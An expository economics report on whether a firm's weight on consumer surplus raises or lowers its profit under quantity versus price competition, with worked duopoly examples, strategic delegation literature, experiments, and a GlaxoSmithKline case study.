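# How the mode of competition changes the effect of a firm's social concern

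## What a socially concerned firm is and how rivals can respond

Economists call a company socially concerned when it pursues something besides its own profit, most often the benefit that buyers get from what it sells. Such companies are studied in industrial organization, the branch of economics that deals with markets where a few firms compete and each must consider what the others will do. Socially concerned companies include nonprofits that sell in ordinary markets and companies with a public purpose in their charter, such as some AI developers. Less obviously, they also include some companies whose owners care only about money.

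A firm that cares about its customers sells more, or charges less, than it would if it cared only about profit. When firms compete by choosing how much to produce, the rival normally responds by producing less, and the caring firm can earn more than if it had cared only about profit. When firms compete by setting prices, the rival normally responds by cutting its own price, and the caring firm earns less. The firm's concern is the same in both cases, so the difference in profit must come from how rivals respond.

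### What the firm maximizes

Kopel and Brand (2012), in *Socially responsible firms and endogenous choice of strategic incentives*, study a firm that maximizes its profit plus a share of consumer surplus, which is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they paid. In general form:

V = π + θ × S

Here π is the firm's own profit, S is the social objective, and θ is the weight the firm puts on one unit of S relative to one unit of profit. A firm with θ = 0 maximizes only profit. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm (2017) use this form in *Strategic Corporate Social Responsibility*, with consumer surplus as S, and note that economists commonly use consumer surplus to represent non-profit motives of all kinds.

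Consumer surplus in V covers every buyer in the market, including the rival's customers, so a concerned firm that lowers the market price counts the gain to people who never buy from it. V does not include the rival's profit, so even at θ = 1 the firm does not maximize total welfare. Because it gives no weight to its rival's losses, a socially concerned firm is a tough competitor.

A socially concerned firm may care about consumer surplus, so that it values each extra sale or price cut for more than the money it brings in. It may care about who wins, as when a firm racing to develop a new technology believes the public would be worse off if a particular rival got there first. Or it may care about harm that falls on everyone, such as pollution or a large accident, whichever firm causes it. Concern for consumers or about who wins makes a firm more aggressive. Concern about shared harm usually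 makes it less aggressive, provided that its own activity adds to the harm.

### How a rival's best choice moves

A firm's best response is the choice that serves it best, given what its rival chooses. In *Multimarket Oligopoly* (working paper 1983, journal article 1985), Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer classified markets by how a firm's best response changes when its rival becomes more aggressive, meaning that the rival raises its quantity or lowers its price. The firms' choices are strategic substitutes if the best response becomes less aggressive, and strategic complements if it becomes more aggressive.

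Strategic substitutes are easy to confuse with substitute goods, such as two brands of coffee. In *A differential game analysis of R&D in oligopoly with differentiated goods* (2019), the firms' goods are substitutes for the buyer throughout, but the firms' choices may be strategic substitutes or strategic complements.

To find out which case holds, one looks at the rival's marginal profit, meaning what the rival gains by competing slightly harder than it does now. At the rival's best response this marginal profit is zero. If it were positive, the rival would go further, and if it were negative, the rival would pull back. Now let the first firm become more aggressive. If that lifts the rival's marginal profit above zero, the rival has a reason to compete harder too. If it pushes the rival's marginal profit below zero, the rival has a reason to ease off. The best response therefore slopes the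 way the marginal profit moves. In symbols, with a₁ and a₂ for the two firms' aggressiveness and R₂ for firm 2's best response,

R₂′(a₁) = −(∂²π₂/∂a₁∂a₂) / (∂²π₂/∂a₂²)

The denominator is negative because firm 2 is maximizing its profit. The slope therefore has the same sign as ∂²π₂/∂a₁∂a₂, the effect of firm 1's aggressiveness on firm 2's marginal profit.

The rule concerns marginal profit, not total profit. An aggressive competitor lowers its rival's total profit in both kinds of market, so the size of that loss does not show whether the rival will retreat or escalate. Bulow and colleagues criticized earlier studies of entry for looking at the total profits of potential entrants. Those studies therefore always recommended that incumbents build excess capacity, but in a market with strategic complements an incumbent does better to underinvest.

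Quantities are usually treated as strategic substitutes and prices as strategic complements, which is correct when demand is linear (each extra unit on the market lowers the price by the same amount). A rival's extra output lowers the price that a firm would get for one more unit, so the firm produces less. A rival's price cut takes away customers, so the firm gives up less by cutting its own price, and it cuts. But Bulow and colleagues point out that either kind of response can arise under either mode of competition. In their example, quantity competition with constant-elasticity demand (a one percent rise in price always loses the same percentage of sales) produces strategic complements. The mode of competition is therefore a good first guess, but the slope of the rival's best response determines whether the firms' choices are substitutes or complements.

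The relevant slope is the rival's, not the concerned firm's own. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, consider a market in which one firm sets a price while the other, for some technical reason, must set a quantity. The price setter gains by overproducing, since that induces the quantity setter to reduce output. The quantity setter gains by holding its output down, since that encourages the price setter to keep prices high. The two firms therefore have opposite incentives to show concern for buyers.

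### The direct and the strategic effect

A small increase in θ changes the firm's own profit by two routes. The firm departs from the choice that would have maximized its profit, which is the direct effect, and its rival changes its choice, which is the strategic effect. Together:

dπ₁/dθ = [∂π₁/∂a₁ + (∂π₁/∂a₂) × R₂′(a₁)] × da₁/dθ

The first term in the brackets is the direct effect. It vanishes at θ = 0 because a profit maximizer has already chosen its aggressiveness so that a small change has no first-order effect on profit. The second term, the strategic effect, does not vanish. It is the effect of the rival's aggressiveness on the firm's profit (a negative number) multiplied by the slope of the rival's best response. For small θ, the direct loss grows with θ² while the strategic effect grows with θ, so whether concern raises profit depends on the rival's response. Fershtman and Judd similarly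 find that if the rival does not react, the marginal gain from moving away from profit maximization is zero at the start, so the firm has no reason to do it.

When θ is large, the direct loss outweighs the gain. This is consistent with Kopel and Brand's finding that concern is profitable under quantity competition as long as it is not too strong.

The remaining factor, da₁/dθ, is positive when concern makes the firm more aggressive and negative when it makes the firm hold back. Combining its sign with the sign of the slope of the rival's best response gives four cases.

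| Effect of a small concern on the firm's own profit | Strategic substitutes | Strategic complements |
|---|---|---|
| Concern makes the firm more aggressive | Rival retreats, profit rises | Rival escalates, profit falls |
| Concern makes the firm less aggressive | Rival takes up the slack, profit falls | Rival eases off too, profit rises |

The same logic applies to any visible step that changes how hard a firm will compete later. *The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy*, a teaching page on a classification by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole, illustrates it with Philips's decision in 1982 about whether to build a plant for pressing compact discs in the United States, with Sony as the likely competitor. If a big plant would keep Sony out, Philips should build big (the "top dog" strategy). If a big plant would only make Sony fight harder, Philips should stay out and hope that Sony does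 the same (the "puppy dog ploy"). Putting weight on consumers' benefit is also such a step, because it changes the firm's motives and therefore how hard it will compete.

The rival's response also changes how much good the concern does. When a firm expands for its customers' sake and the rival cuts output, buyers lose part of what they gained. When the firm lowers its price and the rival follows, buyers gain from both price cuts. Concern for consumers is therefore profitable in markets where the rival's response reduces the benefit to buyers, and costly where it increases that benefit. With concern about shared harm, the response that is better for the firm's profit also reduces the harm more. If the firm holds back and its rival expands, the firm loses profit and total harm falls by less than it would from the firm's restraint alone. If the rival also holds back, the firm earns more and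 the harm falls further.

### Why the rival has to see the concern

The strategic effect exists only if the rival knows about θ. In these models the firms choose at the same time, so each responds to what it expects the other to do. If a firm secretly becomes socially concerned, its rival's expectation and choice don't change, so the direct loss is the only effect.

In the 1980s several economists worked out how an owner could make a change of objective visible to rivals by putting a manager in charge. This is called strategic delegation, and its basic model has two stages. First, the owners of competing firms, who want only profit, each write a contract for a manager. Then the managers learn one another's contracts and choose quantities or prices to maximize what their own contracts reward. Each owner works backwards, predicting how the managers will play under each pair of contracts and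 then picking the contract that yields the most profit.

The contract in John Vickers's 1985 model rewards the manager for profit plus a bonus on each unit sold. According to Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2011), in *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages*, this manager behaves as if the unit cost were lower by the amount of the bonus. Fershtman and Judd use a weighted mix of profit and sales revenue, which also distorts the cost the manager acts on. A rival who has read the contract expects this manager to produce more, and adjusts. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm replace sales with consumer surplus, and suggest that a firm could commit itself by signing a corporate charter or by hiring a manager known for social concern. In this report, a commitment is a choice that rivals can see and that is hard to reverse.

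The outcome again depends on the mode of competition. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, found that delegation brings quantity-setting firms closer to perfect competition and price-setting firms closer to collusion. In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners reward sales when firms set quantities and discourage them when firms set prices. However, Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, show that owners with enough power over their managers' incentives reach the same outcome whichever way the firms compete. With linear demand and constant costs, tying the manager's objective to a mix of the firm's own profit and its rival's can be enough. A single non-negative weight on consumers' benefit gives owners much less control, so the mode of competition still matters.

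Studies differ on how visible a manager's contract must be to rivals for it to commit the firm. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) finds that even slight noise in what the second mover observes eliminates the first mover's advantage. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that contracts rivals cannot see do not work as commitments under certain ideal conditions, including that owner and manager have the same preferences over income and effort. He adds that these conditions typically do not hold, and that a contract written only to motivate a manager or to share risk may then commit the firm as a side effect. *Unobserved Delegation* also finds that delegation can be beneficial, depending on its type, whether the game repeats, and the chance that rivals observe it. Fershtman and Judd think managers would learn one another's incentives through repeated play anyway.

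Many countries require listed companies to publish what their managers earn, but Lekeas and Stamatopoulos relay Katz's objection that such reports give the payments and not the formula behind them. A charter is more informative because it states the rule itself, though often in words too vague to determine a value of θ.

The rival must also be free to respond. Fershtman and Judd note that if a rival's owner has already bound its manager to a fixed output, no contract at the other firm can change that output. They think owners will rarely do this when demand or costs are uncertain, because owners want a manager who can adapt.

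### Sincere and adopted concern

A firm's social concern is sincere if the firm values the social objective for its own sake and would accept lower profit to serve it. The concern is adopted if the owners chose it because it raises profit. For a given θ that rivals can see and believe, both kinds of concern lead to the same market behavior, so a rival's best response is the same.

Strategic and sincere concern appear in different settings. In Planer-Friedrich and Sahm's model, the owners care only about profit and choose the firm's level of social concern, θ, in the first stage. They choose a positive θ under quantity competition and zero under price competition, and a monopolist that faces no threat of entry also chooses zero. A sincere firm keeps its θ in all three cases and loses profit by it under price competition and monopoly. Kopel (2015), in *Price and Quantity Contracts in a Mixed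 Duopoly with a Socially Concerned Firm*, starts from a sincere firm and asks whether it should offer buyers a price or a quantity. The answer depends on how strong its concern is and how intense the competition is, so the mode of competition can itself be a concerned firm's choice.

Sincere and adopted concern also differ in how easy they are to believe. A firm that adopted its concern would profit from quietly dropping it once the rival has adjusted, because its best reply to the rival's new choice is still the one that maximizes profit. A sincere firm would not be tempted to do this, which gives a profit-seeking owner a reason to employ sincere people. Kopel and Brand identify another reason in *Why Do Socially Concerned Firms Provide Low-powered Incentives to Their Managers?*, which is that managers who share the firm's goal cost less to pay.

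The distinction between the two blurs over time. *What to Maximize If You Must* proves that in almost every game, for almost any way of distorting a player's goals, some degree of distortion benefits the player through its effect on opponents. If more profitable firms become more common, selection will not leave a population of pure profit maximizers, and some sincere concern can survive because it happens to raise profit. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm suggest this interpretation of their own model, in which θ is an inherited trait and profit is the measure of success.

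Social concerns other than care for buyers can also depend on the mode of competition. Xu, Zhao and Lee (2025), in *Endogenous choice of environmental corporate social responsibility in a mixed duopoly*, model a state-owned firm competing with a private one. Under quantity competition, the public owner gives its manager positive environmental incentives and the private owner gives negative ones. Under price competition, the signs reverse.

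Actual cases are harder to classify. In 2012 the drug maker GlaxoSmithKline set up a unit for the least developed countries and tied its incentives to sales volume instead of profit, which made its drugs available there at much lower prices. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm present this as concern adopted for strategic reasons, because the company hoped to gain market share. Other drug makers then copied the approach, and competition in those countries grew fiercer. This could equally be escalation or rivals each adopting a concern of their own because they expected to profit. In the models, escalation happens in the second stage and adoption in the first, but the two look much the same from outside the industry.

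## Quantity competition, where rivals cut output

Economists also call quantity competition Cournot competition, after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who analyzed it in 1838. Once the firms have chosen their outputs, the price moves until buyers take the whole amount. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm use a very simple version, which makes the effect of social concern easy to calculate. Two firms sell an identical good, production costs nothing, and the price is

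p = 1 − q₁ − q₂

The firms' outputs are q₁ and q₂, their total is Q, and the price is 1 − Q. The buyer who values the good most would pay almost 1 and so gains almost Q, while the last buyer gains nothing. Adding up all buyers' gains gives a consumer surplus of Q²/2.

### One concerned firm

Let firm 1 put a weight θ on consumer surplus, and let firm 2 care only about profit. Firm 1 then maximizes

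V₁ = (1 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁ + θ × (q₁ + q₂)²/2

Consider what a little extra output does to V₁. Each extra unit sells at the going price, 1 − q₁ − q₂, but it also pushes down the price of the q₁ units that firm 1 already sells. Every other buyer in the market pays less too. Buyers gain q₁ + q₂ from this, and firm 1 counts θ times that gain. It stops expanding when the effects cancel:

1 − 2q₁ − q₂ + θ(q₁ + q₂) = 0

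Solving for q₁ gives firm 1's best response, and the same steps with θ = 0 give firm 2's:

q₁ = [1 − (1 − θ)q₂] / (2 − θ)

q₂ = (1 − q₁) / 2

For every unit that firm 1 adds, firm 2 cuts half a unit. Both equations hold at once when

q₁ = (1 + θ)/(3 − θ) and q₂ = (1 − θ)/(3 − θ)

The price also equals (1 − θ)/(3 − θ), so firm 1's profit is (1 − θ²)/(3 − θ)². The table gives the results for four values of θ.

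| Firm 1's weight θ | Output of firm 1 | Output of firm 2 | Price | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| 1/3 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.281 |
| 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.111 | 0.028 | 0.347 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

Firm 1 earns most at θ = 1/3, because the slope of its profit, (2 − 6θ)/(3 − θ)³, is positive below one third and negative above it. At that point firm 1 sells half a unit and firm 2 a quarter. This is the Stackelberg outcome, which they would also reach if firm 1 could fix its output first and firm 2 had to adapt. Hamada, in *A Duopoly of Strategic CSR Firms*, also finds that a concerned firm facing a profit maximizer ends up in the first mover's position when it can choose its degree of concern. The firms still choose their outputs at the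 same time, but firm 2 knows θ and expects a large output from firm 1.

If firm 2 did not know about firm 1's weight, the same weight would lower firm 1's profit from 0.111 to 0.093. Firm 2 would still produce 1/3, firm 1 would produce 7/15, and the price would drop to 0.2.

Firm 1 earns more than an ordinary profit maximizer for any weight θ between 0 and 0.6. Above 0.6, it loses more from its own overproduction than it gains from firm 2's cut in output. At θ = 1, its best response is to produce one unit whatever firm 2 does. This drives the price down to cost, so firm 2 sells nothing and firm 1 serves the whole market at zero profit.

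Kopel and Brand find that a firm's profit rises with its social concern only up to a point, even when its rival can respond. In their duopoly, the owners of both firms may hire a manager to choose output, and both do. The profit maximizer can therefore respond to its rival's concern by making its own manager more aggressive. Even so, when the two firms' unit costs are similar, the concerned firm has the larger market share and the higher profit. In a later paper on managers' pay, Kopel and Brand find that a profit-maximizing firm always wants a contract that rewards sales, whereas a firm with strong enough concern does better with a fixed wage and a manager who shares its goal. A likely reason is that such a firm already produces a lot, and a sales bonus would push its output further past the profitable level.

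### When both firms choose a weight

So far only firm 1 could choose its objective. But firm 2 also wants profit, and it has the same reason to adopt some concern. If firm 1 has weight θ₁, Planer-Friedrich and Sahm show that firm 2's most profitable weight is

θ₂ = (1 − θ₁)²/(3 − θ₁)

The best weight falls as θ₁ rises, so levels of concern are themselves strategic substitutes. It is 1/3 against a firm with no concern and 1/6 against a firm with weight 1/3.

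When both firms choose their level of social concern at the same time, each picks (5 − √17)/4, or about 0.22. Each then produces 0.39, and the price falls to 0.22. Each earns about 0.086, compared with 0.111 if neither had any social concern. Consumer surplus rises from 0.222 to 0.305, and total surplus (profits plus consumer surplus) also rises.

Neither firm can raise its profit by dropping its concern alone. The table shows firm 1's profit if each firm can choose only between no concern and a weight of 0.22.

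| | Firm 2 has no concern | Firm 2 has weight 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 has no concern | 0.111 | 0.079 |
| Firm 1 has weight 0.22 | 0.123 | 0.086 |

Firm 1 earns more in the bottom row whichever column firm 2 picks. Firm 2 faces the same choice, so both end up earning 0.086. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had chosen otherwise. It is a dilemma only for owners who want profit, since an owner whose social concern is sincere may think the lower price was worth it.

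The formula for θ₂ also shows that the first mover gains only if the rival keeps its old objective. Suppose firm 1 is sincere and keeps its weight at 1/3. A rival that can only choose its output cuts it to 1/4. A rival that can also rewrite its manager's contract adopts a weight of 1/6 and keeps producing 1/3. Firm 1 then earns 0.093, less than it earned with no concern.

Owners could also commit their firms to high output in other ways, such as paying managers a bonus on sales. Andaluz and Jarne, in *Static and Dynamic Approaches to Corporate Social Responsibility as a Strategic Tool*, let two owners choose between paying managers for revenue and paying them for consumer surplus. Both choose consumer surplus, with equal weights. In the running example, profits fall less than they would if both paid sales bonuses, which would leave each firm earning 0.080. A manager who cares about buyers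 cuts output less when the rival expands, because the rival's extra output means more units are sold, so a price cut benefits buyers more. The rival's owner therefore gains less from committing to high output.

The strategic motive weakens as the number of firms grows. The weight each firm picks falls from 0.22 with two firms to 0.20 with three, 0.15 with five and 0.09 with ten, and eventually approaches zero. The damage to profits is still worse with more firms. With three, each earns 0.034, a little over half of the 0.0625 it would earn if none cared.

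This matters when firms must pay a fixed cost to stay in the market. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm take a fixed cost of between 0.034 and 0.04 per firm, at which the market can support four profit maximizers but only two concerned firms. The two remaining concerned firms produce 0.78 in total, compared with 0.80 from four profit maximizers. Competition in concern for buyers therefore leaves buyers slightly worse off. Society as a whole still gains because only two firms pay the fixed cost instead of four.

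Several empirical studies find more social responsibility where competition is stronger, the opposite of the short-run result. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm suggest that firms in crowded markets may be hoping to reduce the number of rivals. This is possible, but the studies measure social responsibility in general, and firms in crowded markets have other reasons to try to attract customers.

### Keeping newcomers out and pulling ahead

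The same commitment can also keep a rival from entering. In the example, a monopolist that faces no threat of entry shows no concern, sells 1/2 and earns 0.25. Suppose instead that a newcomer sees the monopolist's chosen weight before deciding whether to pay an entry cost. If the monopolist shows no concern, the newcomer would choose a weight of 1/3 and earn 0.125 before the entry cost. An entry cost above 0.125 therefore keeps it out even if the monopolist shows no concern.

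For entry costs between 0.0034 and 0.125, the monopolist does best to adopt just enough concern to make entry unprofitable. If entry costs 0.08, for example, a weight of 0.25 is enough. The monopolist then sells 0.57 and earns 0.245, compared with 0.097 if it let the newcomer in. For entry costs below 0.0034, deterrence would take so much concern that the monopolist prefers to share the market. It then chooses a weight of 0.48, and the newcomer chooses 0.11. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm derive from this the testable prediction that established firms should show more social concern than newcomers.

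The effect on buyers depends on the entry cost. At 0.08, two ordinary profit maximizers would have sold 0.67 at a price of 0.33, and the monopolist's concern for consumers raises the price to 0.43. Below about 0.042, the monopolist has to show so much concern that it sells more than the two firms would have, and buyers gain. Buyers also gain at entry costs between 0.111 and 0.125. An ordinary profit maximizer would not enter at those costs, but a firm that adopts some concern would, so the monopolist has to sell more than it would like.

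Here too, the monopolist is tempted to drop its social concern after adopting it. Once the newcomer has given up on entering, the monopolist earns 0.245 with the concern and would earn 0.25 without it. A newcomer that expects the monopolist to drop the concern will enter anyway.

Differences in cost strengthen these effects. If firm 2 pays c for each unit and firm 1 pays nothing, firm 1 chooses the higher weight because its extra output is cheaper to make. With c = 0.1, firm 1 chooses a weight of about 0.29 and firm 2 about 0.15. With c = 1/3, firm 1 chooses 1/2, and firm 2 chooses zero and sells nothing. If neither firm had any social concern, firm 2 could have stayed in business with a cost of up to 1/2. At c = 1/3, firm 1 earns 0.222, compared with 0.198 without social concern. So when a profitable firm also shows more social concern, low costs may explain both.

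### When the rival does not retreat

All of this rests on firm 2 cutting output, which it may not do when the demand line is curved. Let p′ be the slope of the demand curve (a negative number) and p″ its curvature. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm find that concern makes a firm expand and its rival retreat if

(1 − θ)p′ + (1 − 2θ)Qp″ < 0

They call the condition necessary and sufficient, but this looks like a mistake. Each of two equal firms sells only Q/2, so the curvature term should contain Q/2 instead of Q. If so, their condition is sufficient when θ is below one half, but stricter than necessary.

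The difference matters for demand with a constant elasticity e, where a one percent price rise always reduces sales by e percent. At θ = 0 the published condition fails for every such curve, which would mean that the rival never cuts output. With the correction, a rival of equal size cuts output whenever the elasticity is above one. More generally, a profit-maximizing rival cuts output if its market share is below e/(1 + e). This limit is two thirds when the elasticity is 2 and 44 percent when it is 0.8, so in the second case a rival with half the market raises output.

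A rival may raise its output when the demand curve is steeply curved. On such a curve, the price falls quickly at first and then flattens out. Once the concerned firm has pushed the market onto the flat part, the rival can sell more without losing much on the units it already sells. A concerned firm should therefore expect a large rival to raise output when buyers barely respond to price, but it can usually expect a small rival to cut output.

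### Evidence from laboratories and pay contracts

People may also fail to cut output when the theory predicts they will. In *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, Huck, Müller and Normann (2004) had 72 students in Berlin play owners and managers of competing firms. The price was 60 minus total output, and production cost nothing. Each owner chose between paying the manager for profit alone and adding a bonus of 12 for each unit sold, which has the same role here as concern for buyers. Everyone then saw the contracts, and the managers chose outputs.

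In the underlying model, two firms without bonuses each produce 20 and earn 400. If only one owner pays the bonus, that owner's firm should produce 28 and earn 448, while the rival should cut output to 16 and earn 256. Both owners should therefore pay the bonus, and each firm should earn 288.

The owners chose the bonus in only 16 to 27 percent of cases, depending on how the experimenters matched the firms, and in one version nobody chose it in the last five rounds. Cooperation between owners explains part of this, but Huck and colleagues think it cannot explain everything, since the owners cooperated more than people usually do in prisoner's dilemmas and in two of the three versions did so increasingly over time. The managers' behavior matters more. When only one manager had the bonus, that manager produced less than 28 and the other produced far more than 16, so owners were right to avoid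 the bonus.

In the running example, a concerned firm 1 that produces 1/2 earns more than its old profit of 0.111 only if firm 2 produces less than 0.278. Firm 2 therefore has to make more than two thirds of the cut that the theory predicts. If it makes only half of that cut, out of stubbornness or a dislike of coming second, firm 1's concern lowers its profit.

Barreda-Tarrazona, Georgantzís and colleagues ran another quantity-setting experiment, in which owners could reward managers for sales revenue or for beating the rival. Output changed with the contracts in the expected direction but tended to be higher than predicted. This supports the theory better than the Berlin result does, though excess output is again bad for a firm that counts on its rival to produce less.

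Evidence from real companies is thin. Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with complements and substitutes*, describe two studies. Kedia (2006) found that executives' pay depended more on sales and less on profit in industries where a firm's marginal profit falls when its rivals sell more than in industries where it rises. Bloomfield (2018) found that revenue-based pay becomes more common as Cournot industries become more concentrated, which agrees with the result that firms have a stronger motive when there are fewer of them. But both studies concern sales incentives, which are common for many reasons, and neither shows that rivals cut output.

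### GlaxoSmithKline in the poorest countries

Planer-Friedrich and Sahm open their paper with GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), an odd choice for a model in which rivals cut output, since by their own account the other drug makers followed GSK's lead.

GSK set up its unit for the least developed countries in 2010, not in 2012 as they state, according to Pink Sheet's *Mixing Business And Philanthropy Yields Returns For Glaxo In Africa* (2013). The unit was to cover 50 countries, where GSK capped the price of its patented medicines at a quarter of the price in rich countries. Volume was 55 million packs in 2010, and the target for 2013 was 106 million. Fierce Pharma's *GSK tries volume, goodwill, over margins in Africa* puts the unit's profit margin at about 20 percent, compared with GSK's usual 32. GSK therefore did what firm 1 does in the model, and rivals could learn of the plan from its public announcement,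 *GlaxoSmithKline creates a new operating unit dedicated to expanding access to medicines*.

There is some evidence that rivals followed GSK, but it is limited. BioSpace's *Can GlaxoSmithKline Mix Corporate Do-Gooding and Hard-Nosed Business?* reports that Sanofi and Roche were also adopting prices that differ by country, but that GSK had gone further by putting business and charity into one unit. Pink Sheet's *Corporate Responsibility With Teeth* links to a later report that Janssen, like GSK and Sanofi, had formed a group to bring affordable medicines to developing countries, though the Janssen group's first aim was health, not profit. Fierce Pharma describes a different approach by Gilead, which worked with generic drug makers on cheap versions of an HIV medicine.

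The quantity model is consistent with rivals adopting a weaker concern of their own. A rival facing a firm with weight 1/3 adopts 1/6 and, in the running example, does not cut output. Rivals' sales volumes before and after 2010 would show whether any of them did. The model also holds demand fixed, while GSK was trying to increase it. Its managers worked on distribution, import delays and wholesalers' borrowing costs, all of which could have made these countries more attractive to competitors too. Duncan Learmouth, who headed the unit, justified it as an early investment in countries that would not stay poor, not as a way to make rivals cut output.

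The commitment also proved reversible. Bloomberg's *Glaxo CEO Walmsley's Shakeup Continues With Job Cuts in Africa* reports that GSK, under its new chief executive, Emma Walmsley, stopped promoting its drugs to health workers in 29 sub-Saharan markets and relied on distributors. TheCable's *Here's why GSK is leaving Nigeria after 51 years* follows the retreat to Kenya in 2022 and then Nigeria, and quotes a complaint that an Indian seller will charge a fifth of your price. Cheap generics may have mattered more to GSK than Sanofi or Roche did. But the retreat is poor evidence about rivalry, because Sanofi also left Nigeria, and GSK told BioSpace for *GSK, Sanofi Exit Nigerian Market Amid Lingering Foreign Exchange Crisis* that the exchange rate was a factor in its own decision to leave.

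A simpler explanation for the rivals' behavior is that these companies were competing on price rather than quantity. GSK capped its prices and then sold as much as it could, and Sanofi and Roche changed their prices too. A manager who sets prices meets a volume target by charging less, which usually gives competitors reason to do the same.

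## Price competition, where rivals cut prices too

Price competition is also called Bertrand competition, after Joseph Bertrand, who criticized Cournot's theory in 1883. Each firm announces a price, and buyers decide how much each firm sells. This section's example uses differentiated goods, so each firm keeps some of its customers when it charges a little more than its rival. With the identical goods of the quantity example, every buyer would go to the cheaper firm, and the two firms would undercut each other until the price equaled the cost.

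Firm 1 can sell q₁ units at the price

p₁ = 1 − q₁ − γq₂

and the same holds for firm 2 with the numbers swapped. The parameter γ measures how similar the goods are. At γ = 1 they are identical, and at γ = 0 the firms serve separate markets. The example uses γ = 0.5, so an extra unit from the rival lowers a firm's price half as much as an extra unit of its own. Production again costs nothing. Solving the two price equations for the outputs gives

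q₁ = (1 − γ − p₁ + γp₂) / (1 − γ²)

At γ = 0.5, a price cut of 0.03 brings firm 1 another 0.04 in sales, half of which come from its rival.

### How one price cut leads to another

If firm 1 puts weight θ on consumer surplus and raises its price slightly, it earns more on the q₁ units it still sells but loses sales, each worth p₁, at a rate of 1/(1 − γ²). Its customers also pay more on those units, and firm 1 gives that loss weight θ. The rival's customers lose nothing as long as the rival's price stays the same, so although firm 1 cares about all buyers, only its own customers' gains and losses affect the price it sets. Under quantity competition, an extra unit lowers both firms' prices, so the rival's customers count too.

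The best price balances these effects:

(1 − θ)q₁ − p₁/(1 − γ²) = 0

Inserting the demand equation gives firm 1's best response, and setting θ = 0 gives the rival's:

p₁ = (1 − θ)(1 − γ + γp₂) / (2 − θ)

p₂ = (1 − γ + γp₁) / 2

A higher θ lowers firm 1's price whatever the rival charges. Both best responses slope upward when γ is positive, so prices are strategic complements. At γ = 0.5, the rival cuts its price by a quarter of a cent for every cent that firm 1 cuts. Firm 1's cut leaves the rival with fewer customers, so the rival gives up less revenue from them when it lowers its own price.

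### The same concern under both modes

The table compares outcomes when firm 1 has no social concern and when it gives that concern a weight of 0.1, under both modes of competition and with γ = 0.5. Firm 2 maximizes profit throughout. The weight of 0.1 is close to 0.086, the best weight for firm 1 under quantity competition.

| | Quantities, θ = 0 | Quantities, θ = 0.1 | Prices, θ = 0 | Prices, θ = 0.1 |
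|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of firm 1 | 0.400 | 0.371 | 0.333 | 0.315 |
| Price of firm 2 | 0.400 | 0.392 | 0.333 | 0.329 |
| Output of firm 1 | 0.400 | 0.434 | 0.444 | 0.466 |
| Output of firm 2 | 0.400 | 0.392 | 0.444 | 0.438 |
| Profit of firm 1 | 0.1600 | 0.1607 | 0.1481 | 0.1467 |
| Profit of firm 2 | 0.1600 | 0.1534 | 0.1481 | 0.1440 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.240 | 0.256 | 0.296 | 0.307 |

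Firm 1's profit rises slightly under quantity competition and falls slightly under price competition. The direct effect is a loss in both cases. If the rival did not respond, firm 1 would earn 0.1590 under quantity competition and 0.1477 under price competition. The rival's response adds 0.0017 under quantity competition and subtracts 0.0010 under price competition.

The rival's price and sales both fall in both modes. Under price competition, the rival cuts its price but still sells less, because it matches only a quarter of firm 1's price cut. The modes differ only when we compare these outcomes with what would have happened if the rival had not responded. Under quantity competition, the rival's price would have fallen to 0.383 if it had kept its output at 0.400. Because it cuts output, its price falls only to 0.392. Under price competition, the rival's sales would have fallen to 0.432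 if it had kept its price at 0.333, but they fall only to 0.438 because it cuts its price.

This makes real cases harder to classify than the theory suggests. If GSK's competitors sold less or cut their prices in the poorest countries after GSK capped its prices there, either response would fit both modes of competition. To tell the modes apart, one would need to know how the competitors made their decisions or have good estimates of demand.

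Buyers gain from firm 1's concern in both modes, but the rival's response changes the size of the gain. Under quantity competition the rival cuts output, which removes about a fifth of what buyers would otherwise have gained, while under price competition it cuts its price, which adds about a third. Buyers also do better under price competition without any concern (0.296) than under quantity competition with it (0.256), so in this example the mode of competition matters more to them than firm 1's concern.

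### Why profit-seeking owners choose no concern

With a profit-maximizing rival, the slope of firm 1's profit with respect to θ has the same sign as

−[2θ + (1 − θ)γ²]

This slope is negative for every weight from zero to one. The first term is the direct effect and the second is the strategic effect, which equals γ² at θ = 0, so even a little concern lowers profit. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm show that the slope is also negative when the rival has a social concern. Both owners therefore choose a weight of zero, however similar the goods are.

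The same holds if each firm can choose only between no concern and a weight of 0.1. Against a profit maximizer, firm 1 earns 0.1481 without concern and 0.1467 with it. Against a concerned rival, it earns 0.1440 without concern and 0.1427 with it. Profit maximization is better in both cases, so neither firm has any concern in the only equilibrium. Both owners earn more this way than if both firms were concerned, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma.

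Planer-Friedrich and Sahm do not allow weights below zero, but a profit-seeking owner would choose one. If firm 1 could choose any weight, it would pick −1/7, which means counting its customers' gains slightly against its own objective. It would then charge 0.357, its rival would raise its price to 0.339, and firm 1's profit would rise from 0.1481 to 0.1488. Firm 1 would earn the same profit by announcing its price first and letting the rival follow. The rival would earn even more, 0.1535, because it charges less than firm 1 and takes some of its customers. Each owner would therefore prefer that the other firm adopt the negative weight.

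If both owners could choose negative weights, each would choose about −0.155. The price would rise to 0.366, each firm would earn 0.1547, and buyers' surplus would drop from 0.296 to 0.268.

No company could publish a charter that counts its customers' gains as a loss. But an owner can get a similar result by giving the manager a contract that discourages sales, as in Fershtman and Judd's price game, and few people outside the industry would notice.

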